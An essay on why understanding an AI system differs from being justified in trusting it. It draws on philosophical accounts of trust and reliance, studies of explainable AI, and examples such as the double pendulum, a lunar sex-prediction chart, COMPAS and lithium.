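# Why understanding a system is not the same as being able to trust it

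## Transparency, predictability, reliability and trust as separate properties

Understanding a system means grasping why it does what it does, while trusting it means accepting exposure to harm if it fails. Writers on technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), often skip several steps when they draw conclusions about trust from claims about understanding. Some argue that people can trust a system because they understand it, and others that nobody should trust modern AI systems because nobody understands them. Both arguments have an obvious appeal, since a person who knows how a lock works can judge it better than one who does not.

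IBM Research's web page *Trustworthy AI* opens with the sentence "Our trust in technology relies on understanding how it works." A few lines later, the company writes that people are more inclined to trust a technology when they understand it and someone can assess that it is safe and reliable. That assessment is a second condition, and it may account for most of the trust. A good advertisement could also make people just as inclined to trust a technology, whether or not the technology is reliable.

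For the negative version, take Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation. It starts from the size of the most powerful AI systems, which contain trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nobody can read reasons off so many numbers, so the systems are "fundamentally unexplainable and unpredictable". Trust depends on anticipating behaviour, so AI does not qualify. The weak joint is the "and" between unexplainable and unpredictable. The essay's example is a self-driving car that must choose between hitting a child and endangering its passengers, and whose choice nobody could explain by looking at its parameters. That may well be so, but failing to explain one decision afterwards is a different thing from failing to say beforehand how often such cars will brake in time. (The essay has another argument,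 that trust also requires ethical motives, which would apply to a machine that everyone understood.)

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), AI companies do not dispute that they cannot say why their models do what they do, but they tend to argue that one need not fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. They may be right that trust does not require full understanding, but this gives no reason to trust any particular system. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people may rely on trust where explanation runs out, as an inferior substitute for understanding rather than a result of it.

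### What each term describes

Much of the confusion comes from treating all these words as names for features of a machine. Only some of them are.

A system is transparent to a person when the relevant facts about how it works are available to that person. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines transparency as the extent to which information is available to the individuals who interact with a system. Opacity is the lack of transparency, so it is also relative to a person. A lender may keep a scoring rule secret, a patient may lack the training to read a dosing algorithm, and some models are too complex for anybody to follow. Opacity can also depend on circumstances. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that a clinician may have access to a system's documentation but no realistic chance of reading it during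 acute care.

A person understands a system when they grasp why it behaves as it does well enough to say what would change its behaviour. That understanding can become outdated if the system changes. Ferrario and Hatherley examine what happens when a developer retrains or adjusts a model after users have learned how it behaves. The same input now gives a different output, and the users cannot say why. What they know describes the model as it was before the change.

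Predictability, too, is a relation between a system and a person, who can say in advance what the system will do in a given case, or whether it will succeed. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than chance. An explanation then shows its user that it is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the user now has some idea which answers to use.

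Reliability is a property of a system that does what it is meant to do at a stated rate in stated circumstances. The international standard that NIST adopts defines it as the "ability of an item to perform as required", for a given time and under given conditions. "As required" implies a purpose, so we can't judge whether a system is reliable until someone specifies what it is for.

A person relies on a system when they act on the assumption that it will perform. Trust is a person's attitude of accepting vulnerability to another's performance, and philosophers dispute what it adds to reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, which is trustworthy for a given task if it has the properties that make it fit to be trusted with that task. Reliability is usually one of these properties but seldom the only one, since a program that screens job applicants could rank them with perfect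 consistency and still be unfair. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and adds safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness.

Warranted trust is trust that rests on good evidence that the system is trustworthy for the task. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for it by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether the trust changes. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the interface is correlated with model quality. But if someone ruined the model's predictions and left the interface unchanged, this user would still trust it, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly separates warranted trust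 from appropriate trust, since people can trust a system to the right degree for the wrong reasons. The causal test and the demand for evidence mostly agree, because good evidence of performance would have looked different if the performance had been worse.

Official language often blurs the distinctions between these properties. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticizes scholarship and government policy for treating trust as a flat concept, and quotes the 2019 definition from the European Union's expert group on AI, which includes a belief in the other party's predictability as one ingredient of trust. Anyone who starts from that definition has assumed part of the link between predictability and trust without arguing for it.

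### Four everyday cases

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists can write its equations of motion in a few lines, and no part of the mechanism is hidden. But Stony Brook University warns in its notes for a classroom demonstration that two double pendulums will end up moving almost completely differently, however similarly they start. Nobody can measure the starting position exactly, and that small error grows until the forecast is useless.

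It would be too quick, though, to file the double pendulum under "unpredictable". Haham and Kol (2026), in *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum*, studied the moments when an arm swings over the top. With less than 2 units of energy the lower arm cannot do this at all, and anyone who has done the algebra can say so of every such pendulum, every time. Above that energy the flips come at irregular moments, but their average rate does not look irregular. The theory gives it as a ratio:

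R(E) = f(E) / Ω(E)

Here Ω(E) measures all the states open to the pendulum at energy E, and f(E) measures how much of that total crosses the dividing line for a flip per unit time. In computer simulations of an ideal pendulum, the rate averaged over many starting positions matched the prediction to within 1%, and single chaotic runs matched it to within a few percent. So with the same understanding, we can be certain whether a slow pendulum will flip and can estimate well how often a faster one will, but we can say next to nothing about when a flip in the distant future will happen.

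People understand the double pendulum but cannot predict a single case. A published chart for guessing a baby's sex shows a different gap. In the Chinese lunar calendar method, parents look up the mother's age and the month of conception, both by the lunar calendar, on a one-page grid and read off "boy" or "girl". They can say in advance what the chart will answer and which change of month would alter the answer, so by the definition above they understand it.

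The Chinese lunar calendar method of predicting a baby's sex does not work. Villamor, Dekker and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of the Chinese lunar calendar method to predict a baby's sex*, applied it to 2,840,755 births in Sweden between 1973 and 2006. They measured agreement between the predicted and actual sex using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.0002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0009 to 0.0014, although informal reports had put the method's accuracy as high as 93%. The researchers also deliberately entered ordinary calendar dates without converting them, a mistake that websites warn against. Kappa was then 0.0008, so the correct dates did no better than the wrong ones and carried no information about the baby's sex.

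"I would not trust these predictions whatsoever," Villamor said in University of Michigan's *Chinese lunar calendar* (2010), a press release. That verdict was based on birth records, and a closer reading of the chart would not have led to it. Someone might object that the chart is not really understood, because nobody knows why its maker filled in the squares as they did, but learning the maker's reasons would not change the birth records.

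A thermometer that always reads five degrees high is inaccurate but consistent, so anyone who knows about the error can subtract five and get the right temperature. They don't need to know how the thermometer works, which shows that a system can be unexplained and still predictable. Similarly, a chart that predicted the wrong sex every time would be as useful as a perfect one to parents who knew to reverse it. The lunar chart has a kappa of nearly zero, so it has no consistent error to correct.

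The last case is a swindler who borrows ten pounds and returns it on Friday, then borrows fifty and returns that, and some months later asks for ten thousand. The swindler really is reliable for small sums, with a repayment rate of 100% under stated conditions. The lender's mistake is to assume the same rate for a large loan, where nobody has observed it and the swindler has an interest in not repaying. Jacovi and colleagues state that, in general, a test supports trust only if the tested cases match the later ones. A stricter form requires that nothing can pass the test unless it can do what people will trust it to do. A dishonest borrower can repay ten pounds as easily as an honest one, so another twenty small repayments would give the lender almost no more reason to lend ten thousand.

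| Case | Transparent to its user? | Predictable? | Reliable? | What trust would be warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | Yes, the laws are known | The average flip rate, yes; a distant single flip, no | Depends on the purpose: poor for timing one flip, good for a long-run average | In the average only |
| Lunar calendar chart | Yes, the whole rule is in print | Its answers, yes; whether they are right, no | No, equal to a coin toss | None |
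| Thermometer reading five degrees high | It need not be | Yes | Not as it stands; yes after subtracting five | That of a user who knows the error |
| Swindler who keeps small promises | No, the plan is secret | Not to the lender | For small sums | None for a large loan |

### The missing premises

Understanding a system does sometimes justify trusting it. An engineer who has worked out the load on every beam of a footbridge has excellent grounds for walking across. What the engineer has, and the reader of the lunar chart lacks, is a set of further premises:

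1. The account of how the system works is true of the system now in use.
2. It covers the cases in which the person will depend on the system.
3. It shows that the system performs well enough in those cases.
4. The person can use it, with the knowledge, the measurements and the time at hand.

The inference holds when all of these are in place, but in each of the everyday cases one is missing. The lunar chart's users have a true and complete account of its rule, but they can't learn from it how well the chart performs. The lender's picture of the swindler fits the small loans but not the large one. The thermometer's scale implies that the mercury marks the temperature, which is false until somebody finds the error. The double pendulum is harder to place. Its equations cover every future flip, but predicting when one will happen requires a more exact starting position than anyone can measure,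 so the fault probably lies with use.

Jacovi and colleagues arrive at a shorter list. They argue that explaining a model does not in itself produce warranted trust. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning for the task. These conditions cover truth and use, but they are weaker than the premise about performance because the prior idea may be wrong. Someone who believes in lunar charts, for example, will approve of reasoning based on one. Jacovi and colleagues do recognize the opposite problem, in which the user has no prior idea of good reasoning for the task. A small decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple questions, is about as readable as a model can be, yet a layperson may follow every branch of one built for an expert task and have no view on whether the branches are right.

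Performance is probably the easiest of the four premises to skip, because a clear explanation of how a system works can feel like evidence that it works well. NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but adds that these qualities are difficult to check in an opaque one. Transparency seems valuable because it lets people examine a system, though they may find problems when they do.

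Inferring that a system can't be trusted because nobody understands it assumes that only understanding could supply the evidence for trust. A doctor may earn a patient's confidence by citing respectable studies or through a long history of correct diagnoses, and Jacovi and colleagues allow that AI models can likewise earn trust through their reasoning or their behaviour. For behaviour to count as evidence, the test data must be accurate, the world must not have changed much since the data were collected, and the measure must capture what people want from the system. Where those conditions hold, a lack of understanding removes one source of evidence but leaves the other, as with medicines whose mechanisms nobody has identified. Researchers disagree about how much trust behavioural evidence can justify alone. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences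 on AI and society, found a basic tension between those who derive trustworthiness from a system's interpretability and those who derive it from demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system. The two can also work together, because people can use their understanding of a system to judge whether to believe its track record. If the lender had known the swindler's plan, the lender would also have known that the small repayments were no guide to the large one.

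### Where the criticism of "explainability creates trust" came from

Explainable AI develops methods for showing people why a model gave a certain output. Much of the field developed with the promise that explanations would make people trust AI, and for years few authors examined that promise closely. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) named it the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis, the claim that explainability is a suitable means for facilitating a person's trust. They were philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists at Saarland University, writing for software engineers who have to turn a wish for trust into a specification. They collected twelve quotations that assert some plain version of the hypothesis and five more cautious ones, which are mostly about "appropriate" trust.

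Kästner and colleagues contrast the quotations with experiments, only some of which found that explanations raise trust. In one, explaining automated scheduling decisions to healthcare workers made no difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In another, too much information eroded trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also reports a result that does not fit the hypothesis that explanations raise trust. Adding an explanation to the most accurate of three classifiers lowered people's reported trust in it, and adding one to the least accurate had no effect. Kästner and colleagues suggest why explanations might fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system.

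Later results are also mixed. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations of an optimisation program raised people's overall trust scores but not their scores for understanding and predicting the program. This does not fit well with the hypothesis that explanations build trust by improving understanding. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, found that explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with no explanations.

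Such experiments measure an attitude, so they can test whether explanations cause trust, but not whether trust based on understanding is justified. A drop in trust may even be evidence that it is. If an explanation reveals a fault and the user then relies on the system less, the explanation has worked. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of these studies, similarly criticises researchers who aim to increase trust for seeking explanations that help people recognise correct outputs and neglecting their use in catching wrong ones.

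Kästner and colleagues concluded that engineers should aim for trustworthiness first. People can trust a system too much or too little. A judge may put great faith in a racist system for assessing defendants, while an elderly driver distrusts a navigation system that works very well. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. They accept the odd result that the same new cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to her friend the oncologist, who has no insight into it. The two have different evidence about the same detector, and it seems cleaner to count that difference under warranted trust and treat trustworthiness as a property of the machine. Their main point still holds with this wording, since an accurate explanation can justify someone in believing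 that a system works, however it affects the person's feelings. They present this as a matter of theory and leave open which explanations would provide that justification.

Two years later, in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) showed how widespread the assumption was. They sorted 172 papers that discuss trust in AI in some detail by the ethical principle each paper ties it to. Transparency and explainability accounted for 108 papers, nearly five times as many as the 23 for reliability and safety. The papers came from a larger collection on designing AI responsibly, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

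Many of the papers Duenser and Douglas reviewed assumed that explainability or transparency would "build trust", but the data, where there was any, did not establish when that happens or for whom. Some papers also used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which makes it easy to present evidence for one as evidence for the other. Many of the papers on explainability dealt with the technical side of producing explanations, and most of these did not examine whether users could fully understand the explanations. The papers also rarely examined whether the explanations were accurate, although an explanation can mislead by accident or by design, and a developer who wants to win trust has a motive to mislead deliberately.

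## Philosophical accounts of trust and reliance

Whether explanations build trust depends partly on what trust is, and philosophers have disagreed about that since Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when each fails. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with a teacher who starts to leave for class whenever a certain person passes the door, which happens every day at five minutes to noon. If the passer-by does not appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the passer-by had promised to knock and then failed to, the teacher would feel betrayed.

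Reliance requires very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers think that a person can rely on something happening while doubting that it will. People rely on alarm clocks, but they aren't betrayed when one breaks. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, and most of the debate is about what else it requires. The answer matters for AI because a machine may be unable to meet several of the proposed requirements.

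Betrayal is a useful sign of trust, but it probably doesn't define trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car in the hope of making them more responsible, while suspecting that the teenager will abuse the favour. If the teenager does abuse it, "betrayed" seems too strong a word for parents who half expected it. Kelp and Simion (2025), in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators*, add that people can trust God even if God could not possibly betray them.

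### Goodwill, self-interest and commitment

Baier held that people who trust someone count on that person to act out of goodwill towards them, rather than out of fear, selfishness or habit. Onora O'Neill objected that patients may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting goodwill. Relying on someone's goodwill is also not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. In 1996 Karen Jones tried to repair the theory by adding an expectation that the trusted person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. She later gave up the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she rejected "goodwill" in the narrow sense of friendly feeling, and she thought that a sense broad enough to include conscientiousness made the word "a meaningless catchall".

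The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Jones as saying that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her examples of things that have wills, in a generous sense, were firms and government bodies, so including computers would take further argument. A chatbot's considerate answers don't show that it has goodwill, because developers can train a system to sound considerate whether or not it has anything like a will.

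Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, accepts that trustworthiness requires goodwill and looks for it in the people around the machine. She argues that we can trust a whole network, provided that the technology is reliable and the designers, companies and institutions are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every component works. That seems right, so somebody has to examine the network as a whole as well as its members.

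Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest. On his account, trustworthy people want to keep the relationship going, so they make the other person's interests part of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they found out about the one he ignores. An AI model has no obvious stake in whether a customer comes back, though the company selling it does. Like the employer, the company has good reason to serve the interests whose neglect would drive users away, but far less reason to serve those whose neglect they would never notice.

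On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motives. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude fits when there is no commitment. Her example is a colleague who is bad at judging quantities and always brings too much lunch, so you get to eat the leftovers. You may rely on the leftovers, but you can't feel betrayed when they stop unless the two of you have been making plans to eat together.

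With AI, it is hard to say who has made the commitment. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I will check every figure", but it is unclear whether anything has taken on an obligation by doing so. A firm that sells the chatbot as fit for bookkeeping clearly has taken one on. People who say they trust an AI system may therefore really be trusting its makers. Sanford Goldberg holds a similar view about designed objects in general, but Nguyen gives two reasons to doubt that it covers every case. First, the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand or control what they have built. Second, a climber wondering about an old rope cares little about what the manufacturer intended and wants to know whether this rope will still hold after everything it has been through.

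### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen proposes that one form of trust is an attitude of not questioning. Someone who trusts a rope in this way is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold, and also to turn aside questions about accepting it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome this attitude, but it has to be stronger than the evidence that would ordinarily count against believing that the rope will hold. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they have limited attention and can't re-examine everything they depend on.

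Nguyen supports the proposal with cases in which trust disappears while reliance stays the same. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, he no longer trusted other drivers. His estimate of the average driver's goodwill had not changed, and he depended on other drivers as much as before, but he could not stop worrying about them. People who have lived through earthquakes describe a similar loss of trust in the ground, though they still depend on it.

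Nguyen argues that we can feel betrayed by objects, even the ground, when they have become part of how we function, though many philosophers find it odd to speak this way. A collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, but a computer mouse that starts moving erratically provokes a sharper reaction, closer to what people feel when their own memory fails. He allows that "betrayal" may be a metaphor here, but people still go from depending on the thing calmly to depending on it anxiously.

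AI systems easily qualify for this kind of trust. Nguyen's examples include search engines and phone calendars, and people simply go where their calendar sends them. Such trust does not require reasons, since his toddler has none and still trusts him enough to eat whatever he serves. Nguyen also presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, which can occur with or without a belief in someone's goodwill. If he is right, people can obviously trust AI, but it is still hard to say when they are entitled to stop asking whether it works.

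### Whether a machine can have obligations

While Nguyen describes the person who trusts, Kelp and Simion start with the thing trusted and define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should work, even though it has no motives and makes no promises. Similarly, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it tends to perform its function in the way set by its design or history of selection. A system's ability to explain itself would therefore affect its trustworthiness only if explaining were part of its function or helped the system perform it.

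In a symposium on this account in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, Kelp and Simion replied to four critics. One of them, Dong-yong Choi, doubted that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion replied that the obligation is conditional. A satellite navigation unit should guide drivers when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a unit that nobody installs has not failed at anything. This explains why idle devices are not at fault, but it may not answer Choi's doubt, because the standard by which we call a heart defective seems weaker than a babysitter's obligation. Choi also thought that someone who tends to do more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who does just enough. In response, Kelp and Simion compared two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. They thought the sticker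 was a reason to prefer that nursery but did not make it more trustworthy.

Song objected that the account implies that machines can betray us. Kelp and Simion are not sure it does, and they doubt that the implication would be absurd. They distinguish predicting that something will happen from being entitled to demand it. Experience may lead you to predict that a colleague will bring sandwiches, but only a norm could entitle you to demand them, and AI systems fall under norms because they have functions. If betrayal requires more than a broken norm, so that no machine can commit it, then people are mistaken when they say they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. The critic then has to explain why nearly everyone makes this mistake.

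J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised probably the most damaging objection to Kelp and Simion's account. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. Suppose it does this superbly and spreads conspiracy theories in the process. The account then seems to imply that it is maximally trustworthy, which is close to the opposite of what people mean when they call for trustworthy AI. Kelp and Simion accept part of this. They hold that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, just as a man who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how we should use such a system, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

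The reply is consistent, but it leaves out most of what a viewer wanted to know. The viewer wants accurate information from the recommender, while the company uses it for a different task. The viewer therefore has no reason to trust it just because it is trustworthy for the company's task. The example stops being paradoxical if we always specify for whom and for what a system is trustworthy. It also shows that a certificate of trustworthiness that omits these details could be true and still mislead its readers.

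### Why scrutiny competes with trust

Several of these accounts hold that trusting someone involves not checking up on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that beyond some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. Someone who secretly follows a friend's car, for example, hardly trusts the friend to drive straight home. Some precautions are compatible with trust, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car can still trust the teenager. But Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even healthy ones. This complicates the hope that explanations will make people trust AI, because an explanation gives people something to inspect.

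In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, ideally together with a belief that the trusted party is trustworthy. Studies of machine operators often measure trust as an attitude, by questionnaire, whereas an observer can measure monitoring from outside. Reliance with little monitoring and belief in trustworthiness can occur separately, which Ferrario and Loi illustrate with four physicians who use the same diagnostic system.

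| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy | A trained physician who has used it many times and knows its error patterns | A careful physician who finds it useful but only under supervision |
| No well-founded belief | An enthusiast who goes by colleagues' praise or a pleasant interface | A newcomer who has never used it |

The trained physician has the best kind of trust, because a good reason for believing in the system also leads the physician to check it less. Ferrario and Loi say that explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the user to monitor it less.

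Some argue that explaining an algorithm to its users doesn't make it more reliable, and that tests can measure its reliability without an explanation. On this view, a hospital would be wrong to prefer an explainable model backed by a few tests to an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but trust in the improved model should then rest on tests of it. This argument is persuasive as long as the tests resemble the cases the system will face. Where they don't, knowing how the system works can be the only way to tell that its record is misleading.

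Explanations can help clinicians. Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist whose judgement of a skin lesion contradicts the system's. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than physicians with the same level of experience. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that contributed most to the system's answer are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist decides to ignore the system. The explanation helped because the dermatologist was monitoring the system closely, which on this theory means trusting it less.

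The patient, by contrast, trusts the physician and the system together, and this pair may become more reliable when the physician can see why the system gave its answer. Ferrario and Loi conclude that for the public to trust AI, it must be able to trust some users of AI not to trust the AI completely. This sounds odd but is consistent, because the two kinds of trust have different objects. They also propose explainability as a proxy for the pair's reliability, because data on how well physicians perform with AI are hard to collect. This step is weaker, because the proxy is useful only if explanations help physicians catch errors, and Ferrario and Loi, who argue from first principles, leave that question to experiments.

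*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, a 2023 article in *Minds and Machines*, goes further and argues that explainable AI and trusted AI demand incompatible attitudes from people who use AI tools to support their decisions. Explanations can do moral good only if the person deciding monitors the tool and reflects critically on what each explanation contains. This deliberative attitude conflicts with trust in Nguyen's sense, which means putting questions about the tool's reliability out of mind. Nobody can hold both attitudes towards the same tool at once, so an organisation that demands both is asking its staff to do something impossible.

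The argument assumes only that people can adopt towards a tool the attitude they have towards a person they trust, and that organisations sometimes want them to. It does not depend on whether machines deserve trust in the full moral sense. Its scope is narrower than the title suggests. The article grants that explanations also serve people who want to contest a decision about themselves, and investigators who want to know why a system failed. Neither use requires the decision-maker to be undecided.

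### Checking first and trusting afterwards

Checking and trusting can be reconciled by checking first and trusting later. Nguyen explicitly allows this. He defines trust as an unquestioning attitude, but someone can arrive at that attitude by asking many questions. He describes a training method for climbers who know that modern ropes hardly ever break but still cannot stop worrying about theirs. They climb a little above their last anchor and jump off, repeatedly, until falling bores them. After that they can think about the climb. Someone can also keep asking general questions while trusting in particular cases. A psychologist who studies the failures of human memory still trusts her own if she acts without hesitation on her memory of breakfast.

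An AI system could go through something similar. Ferrario and Loi distinguish physicians' use of a system before deployment, when they can try it on test cases and study its explanations, from their use of it with real patients. A physician who has examined the system thoroughly in the first stage might reasonably stop questioning it in the second. The two attitudes are therefore incompatible only when held at the same time, and to that extent the 2023 argument proves less than it appears to.

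Ferrario and Loi concede little to this reply. They say past monitoring can raise later trust, but explanations contribute only if they led to a better model, and ordinary tests must confirm the improvement. This may be too strict, because a physician who has learned from explanations where a system goes wrong knows something about when to consult it, even if the model never changed. But checking beforehand has a more serious limit. Earlier study would not have revealed that the system was using the wrong part of the one image the dermatologist's explanation concerned, and a physician who had stopped asking questions by then would not have looked. Checking beforehand can replace general explanations of how a system works, but not explanations meant to catch a single error when it happens.

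A check also goes out of date as developers retrain models and new kinds of patients arrive. Climbers inspect their ropes between climbs so that they don't have to think about them halfway up a cliff, and hospitals could likewise re-examine a system on a schedule. *Attitudinal Tensions* suggests another arrangement, in which one party questions the system and another trusts it. Auditors could study the explanations while clinicians act on the outputs. Clinicians would then not have to question and trust the system at once, but they would also no longer be a safeguard in individual cases, so an organisation that chooses this arrangement should stop counting the "human in the loop" as protection against single errors.

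Trust also comes in degrees, and a physician might accept most outputs while staying alert to strange ones. This probably describes good practice better than either extreme. It works when errors look strange, but if a wrong answer looks just like a right one, a physician whose trust resists ordinary doubts will accept it. The incompatibility argument therefore survives only as a practical warning that scrutiny uses the time and attention trust was supposed to save.

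### Trust in a specific contract

The conflict arises only if trust means not checking. Jacovi and colleagues instead define trust in an AI system as believing that it will uphold some contract, which they say must be explicit, and accepting vulnerability if it doesn't. The contract can be any behaviour that someone expects of the system. Someone can trust a system in this sense and still check it. Trust also requires risk, so a loan officer can trust an AI credit score only if they see a default as both undesirable and possible. The applicant faces a different risk, an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate, so the two may need the same system to uphold different contracts.

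Accuracy is only one possible contract. Jacovi and colleagues draw others from the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, such as protecting privacy and avoiding unfair bias, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A model that sorts medical samples too badly for diagnosis may still reveal correlations that give researchers a lead, so they could trust it only for that purpose. The contract also depends on context, because a model may do well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples with rare features, even though the task looks identical.

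Jacovi and colleagues count trust in a system as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, but Ferrario and Loi point out that warranted trust can still be too strong or too weak. They imagine a physician who stops checking a system's outputs because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. They count this trust as warranted but not justified, since the feature gives no good reason to stop checking. Evidence can also count against trusting someone who is trustworthy. In Kelp and Simion's example, a prankster surrounds a perfectly trustworthy person with signs of dishonesty, so nobody ought to trust that person.

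In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill warned against trying to restore public trust through ever tighter institutional control, which shows a lack of trust. She has also argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, meaning that people trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust intrinsic when it comes from a system's visible reasoning, and extrinsic when it comes from a sound evaluation of the system's behaviour. Someone who reads the reasoning behind every output is still inspecting the system, so intrinsic trust of that kind saves little effort. Extrinsic trust can save a great deal of effort, because other people may have evaluated the system. A patient who has never seen a diagnostic system's reasoning or test results can have warranted trust in it if the evaluators did their work properly. Much of that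 trust is then in the evaluators.

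## Whether a system must be understood before it can be relied on

Patients who trust a diagnostic system because competent people evaluated it depend on what those people were able to find out. Some philosophers think no evaluation can justify trust in a system that nobody understands, however well it does in tests. Others think good results are enough, and that also requiring an explanation would keep useful systems from people who need them.

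### The argument that trust requires knowing how and why

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires understanding. The argument has five steps:

1. To trust someone with a task, a person needs good reason to believe that they are competent at it and will act on the person's behalf.
2. Acting on someone's behalf means doing the task in a way that fits their interests and values, so how and why it happens matters as much as whether it happens.
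3. Nobody can have good reason to believe this about another party without some insight into how and why that party acts.
4. Deep learning systems, with their billions of parameters, do not allow that insight.
5. Trusting them is therefore inappropriate, even when they are reliable.

The second step relies on the example of a broker. An investor committed to fighting climate change may feel betrayed if the broker earns a good return by knowingly buying into coal power. For the fourth step, von Eschenbach describes Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler programs, but the researchers could not tell a patient what a prediction was based on.

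Von Eschenbach grants that such systems can be more reliable than people. Someone who only wants to rely on a system, without trusting it in the moral sense, could therefore accept all five steps and still rely on it. But the third step looks doubtful even for trust, because the investor can find out about the coal shares by reading a list of holdings, without access to the broker's thinking.

The same goes for von Eschenbach's main example of an unfair algorithm, COMPAS, which several American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. ProPublica journalists compared its ratings with what defendants later did, and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. Other researchers have disputed what this shows about racial bias, but nobody had to see the formula to count the errors. It is hard to tell from the counts why the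 errors fall as they do, though, and someone would need to know that to fix them.

Von Eschenbach also asks for a fairly modest kind of understanding. Patients don't need to know the biology of their disease, only enough about a particular decision to see that it was competent and in their interest. Most patients could not get even that from a neural network, so von Eschenbach places trust in the whole arrangement of people and machines instead. The patient trusts the physician, the physician trusts a technician, and the technician "presumably" understands the explanations. If the technician doesn't, the chain ends with someone who has only test results to rely on, and it is still unresolved whether test results are enough.

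### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Defenders of opaque systems often appeal to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have also long used lithium to stabilise patients' moods, though its mechanism is still uncertain. If a hospital may give lithium because experience and trials support it, it seems inconsistent to insist on understanding how a program reads scans before relying on it.

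Medical explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because the accepted theory was that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had hopes for high doses of beta-carotene, but they stopped one trial early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took it with a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though they are usually based on some theory of the disease. When theories fail this often, a good trial is better evidence that a treatment works than a good explanation is.

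The comparison with lithium supports only a limited conclusion, because a randomised trial is a demanding test. Researchers assign the treatment by chance, so if the treated patients do better, the treatment is very probably the cause. Developers of a predictive model usually run an easier test, comparing its predictions with outcomes in existing hospital records. Lithium is a precedent for relying on AI systems that have gone through trials in actual use, but not for relying on a system just because it has a high accuracy score.

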